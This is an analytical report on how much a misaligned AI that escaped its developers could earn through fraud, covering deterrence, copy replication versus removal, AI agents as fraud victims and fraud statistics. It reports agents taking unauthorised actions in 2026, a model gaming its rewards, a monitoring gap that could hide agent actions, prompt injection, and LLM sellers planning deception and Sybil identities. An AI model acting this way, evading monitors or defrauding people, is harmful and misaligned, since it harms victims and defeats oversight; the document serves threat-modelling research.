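| Gain from the fraud | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected punishment | $15,000 | $7,500 | $107,500 |
| Expected result | $35,000 | $42,500 | −$57,500 |

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to small frauds. If every fraud carries a one in 10,000 chance of exposing an AI that values its future at $10 million, each one costs it $1,000 on average. That is worth it to steal $50,000, but not to collect the $70 delivery fee in Squire's marketplace scam. The AI would therefore avoid the small, high-volume scams that its copies make possible. In practice, stealing $50,000 would be riskier than stealing $70 because the police would take more interest, but it would have to be more than 700 times riskier for the small scam to bring in more money per unit of risk.

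An AI might not be this cautious. If it expects its developers to retrain it next week, it has little to lose by taking risks. An AI with a modest aim might need only one successful fraud. If each copy cares only about itself, it will ignore most of the damage that its exposure would do to the others, and the group will take more risks than is good for it. Human criminals have the same problem, since a careless junior member can bring down a whole ring.

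### How often does fraud lead to punishment?

Becker's *p* is the share of offences that end in a conviction. This is hard to measure for online fraud because nobody can count all the frauds. Many victims are too embarrassed to report what happened, or never realise it was a crime.

The size of Southeast Asia's scam industry suggests that very few of its frauds lead to a conviction. If courts around the world convicted 3,000 of its 300,000 or so workers a year, a worker's annual risk of conviction would be about 1%. If each worker also defrauded 20 people a year, there would be one conviction for every 2,000 frauds. The 3,000 and the 20 are both guesses, but even ten times as many convictions would mean one for every 200 frauds.

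Recovered money is even harder to summarise with an average. One enormous case, such as the disputed forfeiture of Prince Group's bitcoin, can make a year's recoveries look high while most victims get little or nothing back. Seized money may also take years to reach victims, if it ever does.

For an AI, the chance of losing the money matters more than the chance of a criminal charge. But taking back the proceeds of fraud is a weak deterrent unless it happens nearly every time. If each fraud brings in $50,000 and the authorities recover all of it in one case out of ten, a fraud still earns $45,000 on average. To cancel out the gain, they would have to take $500,000 in the one case they solve.

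Courts can fine a person more than he stole, and the threat of jail gives him a reason to pay. The only similar threat to an AI is shutdown, and the authorities can seize only what they find. An AI that kept little cash and spent its income on compute would have little to lose from fines or seizure, though a supplier can cancel prepaid compute.

Qu and colleagues discuss treating a self-funding agent somewhat like a company, which a court could fine or order to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent would pay the bond in advance and forfeit it if it broke the rules, so part of the punishment would be easy to carry out. But an AI that ignored the law wouldn't post a bond unless someone refused to deal with it without one. Qu and colleagues also want people who help deploy such agents or profit from them to remain liable for harm. That may be more useful against fraud, because launderers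 and the owners of hosting companies can go to prison even if their customer can't.

### What the developers did in 2026

The best recent evidence of how people respond to misbehaving AI agents comes from the agents' developers. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after agents took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

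| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Different times for different runs |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
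| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |

The first two entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the Anthropic entries come from that company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The length of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

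Some of the measures described in the press coverage were not responses to the agents' actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions about 150 product engineers who moved to security, reliability and privacy work, but they moved as part of an effort that Anthropic had begun in April. Anthropic also delayed the start of training on a new base model by more than a month. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, it did so to guard against theft of the model's weights.

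The developers also tried to make detection faster and more certain. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI describes it as a step staff take. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers. Anthropic built a system that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

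A developer can act against an agent it suspects more quickly than any police force can deal with fraud, because it doesn't need an extradition treaty or proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can also stop work unrelated to that agent, as OpenAI did when it halted whole categories of research.

But these systems were still under their developers' control. OpenAI could monitor a model's internal activity and reasoning as well as its actions, whereas a bank sees only a customer's transactions. By contrast, no single company could pause an AI that ran on machines rented from several suppliers under false names. Even inside OpenAI, detection wasn't certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses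 that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

The pauses only partly support the idea that exposure would end an AI's whole project. The developers lost time and money, and models that had done nothing wrong were delayed, but OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October. Anthropic warned potential investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites market pressure as one influence on how long such efforts will last.

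The changes a developer makes during a pause might matter more to a misaligned AI than the pause itself. In February, before these incidents, Anthropic undid three days of a model's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. For an AI that wanted to keep its aims, losing them this way could be as bad as shutdown. An AI outside its developer's control would no longer face that risk, but it would have to pay for its own machines.

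### Starting copies faster than anyone removes them

An AI that had left its developer's servers would survive for as long as it could replace the copies it lost. Qu and colleagues express this as a race, in which the AI persists when

new copies started per week > copies removed per week

Suppose a misaligned AI has 100 copies running, and each week it starts 10 new copies and loses 8 for every 100 it has. It grows by 2% a week and has about 280 copies after a year. If it loses 12 per 100 instead, it shrinks by 2% a week and ends the year with about 35. Defenders can therefore shrink the population by catching slightly more copies each week than the AI can replace, even if they miss most of them that week.

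Fraud brings in money for new copies of the AI, but it also gives victims a reason to get the existing copies removed. Unlike an honest freelancer's satisfied customers, fraud victims may complain to the bank, the marketplace and the police. A complaint will usually close an account before it stops any copy of the AI, because the account and the server belong to different companies. But each payment leaves a record, so if the AI pays for its servers with the proceeds, investigators can sometimes follow the money from a victim to a hosting bill. Laundering makes this harder, but the AI would have to pay for it.

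The race therefore limits how much fraud an AI can commit. If one fraud in 100 leads to the removal of a copy, and the AI can replace 15 copies a week, it can commit 1,500 frauds a week without shrinking. At $70 each, that comes to $105,000 a week, or about $5.5 million a year. Running more copies wouldn't raise the limit, because they would reach the same 1,500 frauds sooner. To earn more, the AI would have to steal more from each victim, provoke fewer complaints that get a copy removed, or find more places to run.

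Money would probably not limit the replacements. If each cost $500 to set up, 15 of them would cost $7,500 a week, about 7% of $105,000. Suppliers' identity checks could be a much tighter limit, especially if suppliers share information about the accounts they have closed.

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers, platforms and governments can make self-funding agents rarer but can't rule them out, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. That is plausible for an agent that only needs to survive. A copy that sits quietly on one server and cheats nobody gives people little reason to remove it, but it needs another way to pay for the server. The condition also compares averages, so it misses the risk that a shared flaw could expose most of the copies at once and finish the AI even during a week when it was otherwise growing.

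## Could an AI defraud other AI agents instead of people?

Complaints from human victims help people find and remove a misaligned AI's copies, but an AI agent may never notice that it was defrauded. How much a dishonest AI could earn by defrauding agents depends on how much money they control and how long the same trick keeps working.

### How an agent differs from its owner

An agent spends someone else's money with the owner's advance permission. NatWest's *Agentic payments* describes agents making payments "within predefined permissions and boundaries". A romance scammer can persuade a lonely person to empty a savings account, but persuading an agent can't get it past a limit that the bank enforces. If each agent can spend only $50, an AI would have to defraud 200 agents to take $10,000.

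Agents can also mistake a stranger's text for their owner's instructions, which people mostly don't do. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, such as web pages, emails and product descriptions, and a language model receives all of it as text, along with its owner's instructions. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a page or document, and the agent follows it as if the owner had given it. A person who found the same sentence in an invoice would probably wonder who wrote it. But an agent can also fall for an ordinary lie, such as a fake shop with a fake discount, without any hidden text.

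Romance-baiting takes weeks, but an AI agent might find a shop and pay it within a minute. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents acted for customers and others for businesses such as restaurants. Every model tested tended to accept the first offer, so a fast reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. In such a market, a dishonest seller that replied first wouldn't have to be very convincing. But honest sellers can automate their replies too, and a developer could make its agents wait for several offers before choosing.

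Thousands of agents may also run on the same model, so a lie that fools one of them has a good chance of fooling the others. A misaligned AI's own copies have the same weakness.

### How much agents buy

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which AI agents act for one or both sides. In 2026, agents seem to do much more searching than paying. The British department store John Lewis has said that 2.5% of its searches come from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the London security think tank RUSI. But a customer who asks an agent to find a coat may still pay for it in person.

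A survey in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) shows a similar gap. Half of Americans said they had bought something with the help of AI, and 22% start their product research with an AI tool. Only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay, and probably fewer do.

The payment industry is still working out how AI agents should pay. In September 2026, EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was collecting comments on a draft framework for agents, according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa has signed up several Australian banks for a programme to prepare for agent payments. An executive at one of the banks called it a "first practical step".

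Trade between agents, with no person on either side, is smaller still. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate of just over $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, Virtuals, and warn that nobody has audited the figure. That is about a tenth of the $30 million a year that one scam division of 300 people might bring in. The market could grow quickly, though. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quotes Mastercard's chief product officer, who expects agents to buy services from each other in "very high volumes, very small values".

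### Fake shops

Fraudsters can already profit from AI assistants that can't make payments. RUSI describes how this happened with Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer that went into administration in January 2026. Another retailer, Next, bought the brand, and the original website went offline. Fraudsters then copied the site to catch customers still looking for the shop. In June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions. Customers still had to pay the fraudsters themselves, but an assistant they were inclined to trust had recommended the sites.

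Wu, Liu and colleagues (*ScamWorld*, 2026) tested what happens when the agent itself can pay. They rebuilt 363 scam websites in 26 languages and ran them where no real money could change hands. They then gave agents based on six models ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. In one case, an agent sent a $150 deposit to a private owner, although the website stated that the deposit wouldn't count towards the rental.

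The agents paid or handed over what the fraudster wanted on between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scam sites. They made payments more readily than they gave away passwords or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Yet when Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether the sites were scams, the models recognised between 88% and 100% of them. The models could usually spot the fraud but didn't use that ability while they were busy with a task. Some remarked on the suspicious terms and then went ahead, because they took the user's request as permission to accept them.

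These rates don't show how often an agent would lose money in ordinary use, because each test began with the agent already on the website. They might also understate how often an agent that reaches a scam site would be cheated, because Wu and colleagues made sure that every site displayed a warning sign before the final step, adding one to about half of the sites. A fake shop outside the test may look normal until the goods fail to arrive. No people took the same test, so it is unclear whether an agent is easier to cheat than its owner. Squire's buyers can't show this either, because they were models standing in for people.

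### Markets in which agents sell to agents

Unlike a single website, a marketplace can give buyers some protection by showing them how earlier buyers rated each seller. A dishonest AI can weaken that protection with Sybil identities, which are many false identities that one actor runs to appear independent. If one gets a bad reputation, the AI drops it and opens another.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated this kind of fraud in a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all language models, over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. It had only poor cars but described them as better ones, and it wrote in a different style for each seller. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, with each seller's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. When the rating of one of its sellers fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller with a new one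 that started at 0.8.

With three identities, the deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it made up three-quarters of the sellers but still took only 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Meanwhile, the number of bids fell from about ten per round to six as buyers turned down more listings.

If an average bid was worth the same in both markets, the deceiver's income rose from less than 0.5 bids per round to between 0.6 and 1.0, while the honest sellers' income fell from at least 9.5 bids to about 5. Distrust doesn't explain all of that fall, because there were also only three honest sellers instead of nine. Still, the deceiver gained less than one bid per round in a market that lost four. Although a misaligned AI wouldn't mind the other sellers' losses, it would have reason to avoid losing customers. The simulation also gave out new identities freely, whereas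 a real marketplace might require identity checks.

The buyers could have done better, because the deceiver's ratings fell to 0.4–0.5 while honest sellers' ratings stayed nearly perfect. Instructing the buyers to be sceptical cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% in the market with six false sellers, with little loss of trade. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to buy more carefully, which raised its detection rate for false sellers from 88% to 92%. But its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17% and 33%, so it missed many good cars.

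A misaligned AI wouldn't be the only liar in such a market. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings under pressure from competitors. The models invented features in 63–80% of cases, despite instructions to be honest. The researchers then designed a penalty that lowers a merchant's rating when the merchant gets more complaints than an honest seller would get by mistake. Combined with a reminder to watch its rating and sales, the penalty sharply reduced the lying. But it deters only sellers that intend to keep their rating, and a seller with Sybil identities can abandon a bad rating and trade under another identity.

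Sellers in another experiment made similar plans. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o sellers about their plans before each move. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63% of the answers showed an intention to return under a new identity. Nobody had instructed the sellers to do either, but the questions may have given them the idea, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

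Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which a cheated buyer could collect. An honest sale of a good product earned the seller $4, and passing off a bad product as a good one earned $6. The deposit was $8, and it cost the buyer $1 to make a claim. If *q* is the chance that a cheated buyer claims, lying about a product with a deposit earns on average

$6 − $8*q*

which is less than $4 once *q* is above 25%. So the deposit makes honesty pay even if most cheated buyers do nothing. It also makes Sybil identities more expensive, since each one has to put up deposits of its own.

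Average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 when deposits were available, while total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the counterfeit share dropped from about 13% to 3%. The protection was weaker when the sellers believed they were in a price war, where counterfeit sales fell only from 9.8 to 8.0. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied a lot between them.

A deposit doesn't help a buyer who never discovers the fraud. Someone who pays a mechanic for a new part often can't tell whether the car needed one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate markets of this kind, with four experts and four customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the experts knew which. An expert could cheat by providing the cheap treatment, which solves only small problems, and charging for the expensive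 one.

When the experts had instructions to maximise their own earnings and the market lasted only one round, the customers did not buy. Over 16 rounds, the experts lowered their prices, and from the fourth round onwards almost all the customers bought. The experts still intended to cheat nearly every time. In the version where customers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, the four customers earned $55 in total over the whole game, when they would have earned about $102 by never buying anything. The customers seemed to consider only whether the price was low, not what the expert had to gain by cheating.

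These are promising customers for a misaligned AI, but the experts who cheated them didn't earn much. In the version without recognisable experts, each expert earned an average of $1.31 per round. Human experts in an earlier laboratory version of the game earned $2.36 and cheated somewhat less, although the human figure includes small payments for rounds without customers. When every seller is dishonest, they compete on price and lose much of the gain from cheating.

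Experts instructed to care about fairness or the total payoff hardly ever gave a customer too little treatment. When experts were liable for solving the problem, all the customers took part even if the experts were selfish, though the selfish experts still overcharged. The simulation enforced liability automatically, which is much harder to do with an anonymous AI that can disappear.

### How long one trick keeps working

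Suppose an AI discovers a deception that works on 20% of the agents using a particular model, which is within the range Wu and colleagues found. The AI reaches 10,000 new agents a day, and each one it fools pays once, up to its spending limit. The AI's total takings depend on that limit and on how soon someone fixes the problem.

| Spending limit per agent | Fixed after 2 days | Fixed after 30 days |
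|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80,000 | $1.2 million |
| $100 | $400,000 | $6 million |
| $1,000 | $4 million | $60 million |

The figures are before costs, and the AI would need accounts that could receive 2,000 payments a day without a bank closing them, which would be difficult for the same reasons as with human victims. But the table shows why agents could be either very good victims or very poor ones. One script might cheat 60,000 agents in a month with no further conversation, which a fraud ring could hardly do with people. But a developer might also be able to make 300,000 agents immune to the scam overnight, and no one can do that for 300,000 people.

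It isn't known how reusable a deception is, because Wu and colleagues gave each agent only one attempt per website. If an agent falls for 20% of the sites, every copy of the model might fall for the same 20%, or each copy might have a 20% chance of falling for any given site. The first possibility is much worse for the agents' owners, because a fraudster with access to the same model could learn in advance which deceptions work and use only those. But it would also make the problem easier to find and fix, since developers could run the same tests.

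An agent can also keep a complete record of what it read and did, while human victims may not remember exactly what the scammer wrote. Investigators could find the website, the receiving account and the time of the payment in one cheated agent's log, and a developer could search other agents' logs for the same account. These records help only if somebody notices the loss and checks them.

The easiest improvement might be to have a second copy of the model check each new seller before the agent pays. The models in ScamWorld were good at this when Wu and colleagues asked them directly, but they also mistook up to 9% of the legitimate sites for scams. If only one shop in 1,000 is fraudulent, a 9% error rate would block about 90 honest shops for every scam. Two of the six models made no such mistakes, but the test included only 53 legitimate sites, too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent.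 Adding a one-sentence warning to the agents' instructions made them less likely to fall for scams but also less likely to finish honest purchases. An owner could avoid much of this trouble by restricting the agent to known suppliers, but the agent would then never find a cheaper one.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

The law was written for people who approve their own payments. RUSI gives the example of a small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to use different bank details, and the agent pays. The owner never approved this payment or clicked on anything suspicious.

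Victims in the UK have two main ways to get their money back from a bank. One covers payments that the customer didn't authorise. But a customer can consent in advance, and this owner had knowingly allowed the agent to pay invoices, so the bank could argue that the payment was authorised. The owner could reply that permission to pay a supplier doesn't include permission to obey a fraudster's instructions. The rules don't make clear who is right.

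The second kind of refund, available since October 2024, covers customers whom a fraudster tricks into authorising a transfer. Small businesses of this size qualify, but the rules define the fraud as deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The payment could therefore qualify for neither refund, the first because it was authorised and the second because no person was deceived.

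The position in the US may be worse for the customer. The CBA, a trade association for American banks, warns that the federal limit on consumers' liability for unauthorised payments may not apply to agents. If people give their card to someone who then buys something they didn't want, they may have to bear the loss, and the same could be true if they give it to an agent. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, also raises the technical question of how payment law can keep its strict requirements when an AI may respond differently to the same request.

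In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published a set of principles for agentic commerce. According to PYMNTS, they warned that agentic commerce could increase fraud, that criminals might impersonate agents or merchants, and that it was unclear who would be liable when something went wrong. The banks have an interest in raising these concerns because they would like others to share the losses.

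A fraudster keeps the money whoever bears the loss, so liability affects a fraudulent AI's income only indirectly. Banks that had to refund every mistake would probably set lower payment limits and delay payments to new recipients. If customers had to bear the losses, fewer of them would let agents make payments. The fraudulent AI would do best if the losses fell on people who didn't check their statements, because then nobody would have much reason to stop it.

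### How much of this would be new money?

The fake Russell & Bromley shops are an old kind of fraud that now reaches victims through AI. A chatbot's recommendation doesn't increase the total amount stolen through fraud if the customer would have found the same shop through a search engine, and neither does an agent's payment if its owner would have fallen for the shop anyway.

By a rough calculation, agents could make little difference to losses from fake shops in 2026. If agents account for 2.5% of shopping, as they do for searches at John Lewis, and 24% of their users let them pay, they would make 0.6% of purchases. This combines British searches with American survey answers, so it is only a guess at the scale. Losses to fake shops would rise by 0.6% if agents fell for them twice as often as people do, and drop by 0.6% if agents never did. But if agents made half of all purchases, the same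 doubling would raise those losses by 50%.

AI agents could make other kinds of fraud harder. Romance-baiting relies on a person's loneliness and hope of getting rich, and an agent that only buys groceries has neither. An agent that managed its owner's bank account might even question a large transfer to an unknown investment platform, though the owner might not listen.

The clearest source of new money is trade that wouldn't exist without agents, such as the tiny payments that Mastercard expects them to make to each other for data and services. An AI that sold worthless data for one cent to a million agents a day would take in $10,000 a day, and hardly any owner would complain about losing a cent. But in 300 days that would add up to $3 million, the entire amount that agents are thought to have spent with each other on Virtuals, so a fraud of this size would need a much larger market.

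## Do fraud statistics understate or overstate what such an AI could earn?

Published annual fraud totals range from about $13 billion for Cambodia's scam industry to almost $600 billion worldwide, and none measures what criminals have left to spend. They probably understate what fraudsters as a group take, because most victims never report a loss. But they greatly overstate what a single newcomer could earn, even an AI running thousands of copies of itself.

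### What each total counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of all internet crime from people and companies. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives IC3's total for losses in 2025, of which fraud made up 85%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a database of frauds that consumers report, including frauds by phone. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives the latest total, and the FTC (2025) has also estimated how much higher the figure would be if everyone reported their losses.

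Nasdaq Verafin, which sells banks software for detecting financial crime, publishes a global estimate in its *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026). Analysts combined more than 500 existing figures and extrapolated to fill the gaps. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* quotes a lower estimate from Interpol. Hansen's figure covers only Cambodia and measures the scam industry's revenue rather than its victims' losses.

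| Total | Amount | Year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 2025 | Internet crime, including $17.7 billion of fraud |
| Reports to the FTC | $15.9 billion | 2025 | Consumer fraud, online or not |
| FTC estimate with unreported losses | $31.3–195.9 billion | 2024 | Consumer fraud, online or not |
| Nasdaq Verafin's estimate | $579.4 billion | 2025 | $517.4 billion of bank fraud and $62 billion of scams, worldwide |
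| Interpol's estimate | $442 billion | 2025 | Financial fraud worldwide |
| Cambodian scam revenue | $12.9 billion | 2023 | What scam operations in the country take in |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some money several times. Suppose a woman in Chicago tells the FBI that she lost $10,000 to a fake investment platform run from Cambodia. The FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC, so both agencies may count her loss. Nasdaq Verafin's estimate may include it too, since it uses FBI data and counts losses by where the victims live. The Cambodian figure may also include it, since it counts losses by where the scammers work.

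Comparing the totals is also risky because their definitions of fraud differ. Almost 90% of Nasdaq Verafin's total is bank fraud involving cheques, credit cards and transfers between accounts, including fraud by customers against their own bank. Most of what the scam compounds do would fall under the other $62 billion, of which about $21 billion was in the Americas. The FTC's lowest estimate for American consumers alone, from an earlier year, is about 50% higher than that $21 billion.

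Thirteen US federal agencies work against scams without a common definition of one, according to *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the GAO. The FBI's complaint form has no box for scams, so analysts read each victim's description and assign a type of crime. When the GAO asked for a total, the FBI put 2023 scam losses at $10.55 billion. The GAO wants the agencies to agree on a definition and produce a single estimate, but the FBI has declined both requests.

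The estimate that Cambodian scams take in $12.9 billion a year is hard to reconcile with what Hansen reports from inside one compound. Payroll sheets suggest that many workers there brought in only a few thousand dollars a month, well short of their target. At $3,000 a month each, Cambodia would need about 358,000 scam workers to reach $12.9 billion, which is more than the UN's minimum estimate of 300,000 for all of Southeast Asia. The compound may not be typical, since Hansen's source there was targeting people in southern India, who have less money to lose than Americans. Still, the revenue estimate could easily be too high.

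Two estimates of scam revenue are easy to confuse because both are given as 40% of GDP. Hansen puts Cambodia's scam revenue at the equivalent of about 40% of the country's GDP, while Amerhauser and Thill cite an estimate that scams in the Mekong region bring in the equivalent of 40% of the combined GDP of Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which is a much larger sum. Both comparisons are loose, because GDP measures production and scams only move money.

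According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the FBI recorded $893 million of losses in 2025 from AI-related scams, such as fake calls in a relative's cloned voice. This is about 4% of all the losses it recorded. The figure covers criminals who use AI as a tool, and presumably leaves out victims who never realised they were talking to an AI. It therefore gives no indication of what an AI acting for itself could earn.

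### How much fraud goes unreported?

The upper figure of $195.9 billion is about 15 times what Americans reported to the FTC in 2024. It comes from a study that compared the customer records of nine companies the FTC had taken to court with complaints about those companies. The study found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

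The FTC then divided the reported losses by these rates. People had reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger ones, so the estimate is

$0.154 billion ÷ 0.02 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. But losses of that size make up 93% of the money in the FTC's reports, so nearly the whole estimate depends on a reporting rate that the study never measured. The FTC's lower estimate assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it:

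$0.154 billion ÷ 0.02 + $0.791 billion ÷ 0.067 + $11.8 billion ≈ $31 billion

The two estimates differ by $165 billion, entirely because of how they count large losses, which come to $11.8 billion in the lower estimate and about $176 billion in the higher one. The FTC calls the lower estimate "very conservative", and it surely is, because some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to tell anyone. But the study also found that people complain more often when they lose more, so the 6.7% complaint rate behind the higher estimate may well be too low for someone who has lost $200,000.

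The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, uses a simpler method in *The Scam Economy*. It multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of fraud victims go to the police. This produced the headline figure in its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But the 14% is a share of victims, and if people with large losses report more often, the FBI's figure already includes more than 14% of the money lost and the multiplier is too high. The federation also applies the multiplier to data breaches and ransomware, although the survey was about fraud.

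Americans probably lose at least two and a half times as much to fraud as they report to the FTC, and nobody knows whether the true figure is as high as 15 times. An estimate of an AI's income based on these losses would therefore be very uncertain, even before accounting for the differences between an AI and a fraud ring.

### Which corrections raise the estimate and which lower it

One could estimate an AI's income by taking a share of reported fraud losses and subtracting what a fraud ring of that size would spend. The table shows whether each correction would raise or lower that estimate.

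| Correction | Receipts | Net income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting | Up | Up | Most victims don't report their losses |
| Losses that never reach the operators | Down | Down | Banks charge fees, and the police freeze some payments |
| Laundering | No change | Down | An AI may have to pay its helpers more |
| Frauds needing physical presence | Down | Down | Some totals include cheques, cash and gold |
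| Labour saved | Up | Up | Cheap conversations make smaller victims worthwhile |
| Saturation | Down | Down | Copies compete for victims, accounts and money mules |
| Missing protection | Down | Probably up | Partners can steal more safely, but there is no compound to protect |
| Absent deterrence | Probably up | Probably up | An AI can't go to prison, though it may fear exposure |
| Stronger response | Down | Down | More fraud gives banks and police more reason to act |
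| AI victims | Slightly up | Slightly up | AI agents still make few payments |

Counting how many corrections raise the estimate and how many lower it would be misleading, because they differ so much in size. The correction for fraud that requires someone to be physically present is one of the smaller ones. Cheque fraud accounts for nearly $39 billion of Nasdaq Verafin's total, or about 7%, and some of it probably requires a person to handle paper, though an AI could hire someone to do that.

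The losses that never reach the operators are harder to measure. An FBI team asks banks to freeze payments when victims report them quickly enough. In 2025, it handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the cybersecurity site Security Point Break (2026). But $679 million equals only about 3% of the losses reported to the FBI that year, so freezing payments takes little from fraudsters overall. Fraudsters may also lose a few percent to fees, and they lose more to dishonest mules.

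A refund, by contrast, reduces a victim's loss without taking anything from the fraudster. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation of Zelle, a payment service that American banks own. In 2023, when victims had been tricked into paying, its three largest owners refunded them only 12% of the time. A statistic that subtracted refunds from losses would understate fraudsters' receipts, though not by much at that rate.

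Across all fraud against Americans, then, the operators almost certainly take in more than victims report losing. Even if only 70% of the money reached them and the FTC's lowest estimate of total losses were right, they would take in about 1.7 times the losses reported to the agency.

In the invented example of a $100 loss, the ring netted $25 and the AI netted $60. Treating the full $100 as income would overstate what either could spend, but assuming that the AI keeps only $25, like the ring, would understate its net income by more than half. Estimates of usable compute need a further correction, because each dollar would probably buy less compute for an AI that wanted thousands of GPUs.

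### An estimate for investment scams

Investment scams are probably the best category for a worked estimate. They account for about half of the losses reported to the FTC, they happen mostly online, and the romance-baiting schemes run by the scam compounds end in an investment scam. Americans reported $7.9 billion in investment scam losses to the FTC in 2025. Using the FBI's figure of $8.6 billion would raise the results by only 9%.

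A few very large losses make up much of this money. The FBI received 72,984 complaints about investment scams, so the average loss was about $118,000. The FTC puts the average individual loss at over $10,000, which would make sense if that figure is the median, with half the victims losing less. An AI that collected only small sums would miss most of this money.

In the estimate below, only the reported losses are data. The two under-reporting factors are 1 and 15, based on the FTC's assumptions that everyone reports large losses at the low end and 6.7% of people do at the high end. The other factors are assumptions. The low and high shares left after costs are roughly those of the ring and the AI in the invented example.

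| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses in 2025 | $7.9 billion | $7.9 billion | 1 |
| Factor for under-reporting (FTC assumptions) | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Share that reaches operators (assumed) | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Share of those receipts that the AI takes (assumed) | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| **The AI's receipts** | **$5.5 million** | **$5.3 billion** | **about 960** |
| Share left after costs (assumed) | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
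| **The AI's net income** | **$1.7 million** | **$3.7 billion** | **2,250** |

The range from $1.7 million to $3.7 billion is too wide to be much of an estimate, but the last column shows which factors matter. The AI's share of the market contributes the most uncertainty, followed by under-reporting. If we knew the AI's share exactly, the highest result would still be 45 times the lowest, compared with 150 times if we knew only the reporting rate exactly. The most obvious difference between the AI and a fraud ring is that the AI saves on wages and guards, but this affects only the row for costs, where the high figure is 2.3 times the low one.

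This ranking depends on the assumed ranges. If we were confident that the AI would take between 1% and 5% of the market, under-reporting would be the bigger concern. But that confidence seems hard to justify, because the share depends on how fast the AI can find accounts and people to receive its money.

The two shares would require very different numbers of money mules. Suppose that victims' money arrives in transfers of $10,000 and that banks close a mule's account after one in every ten transfers. To take in $5.5 million a year, the AI would need about 11 transfers and one new mule a week. To take in $5.3 billion, it would need more than 10,000 transfers and about 1,000 new mules a week. Recruiting one mule a week seems quite feasible for a persuasive AI, but banks and police could hardly overlook the recruitment of 1,000 a week.

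The high estimate also looks doubtful because multiplying the reported losses by 15 implies that operators receive about $107 billion a year from investment scams on Americans. Nasdaq Verafin estimates $62 billion for scams of all kinds worldwide, and Amerhauser and Thill estimate tens of billions a year for Southeast Asia's scam industry. Those estimates could be too low, but a factor of 15 is probably too high for losses this large. With a factor of 3, the AI's highest net income would be about $750 million.

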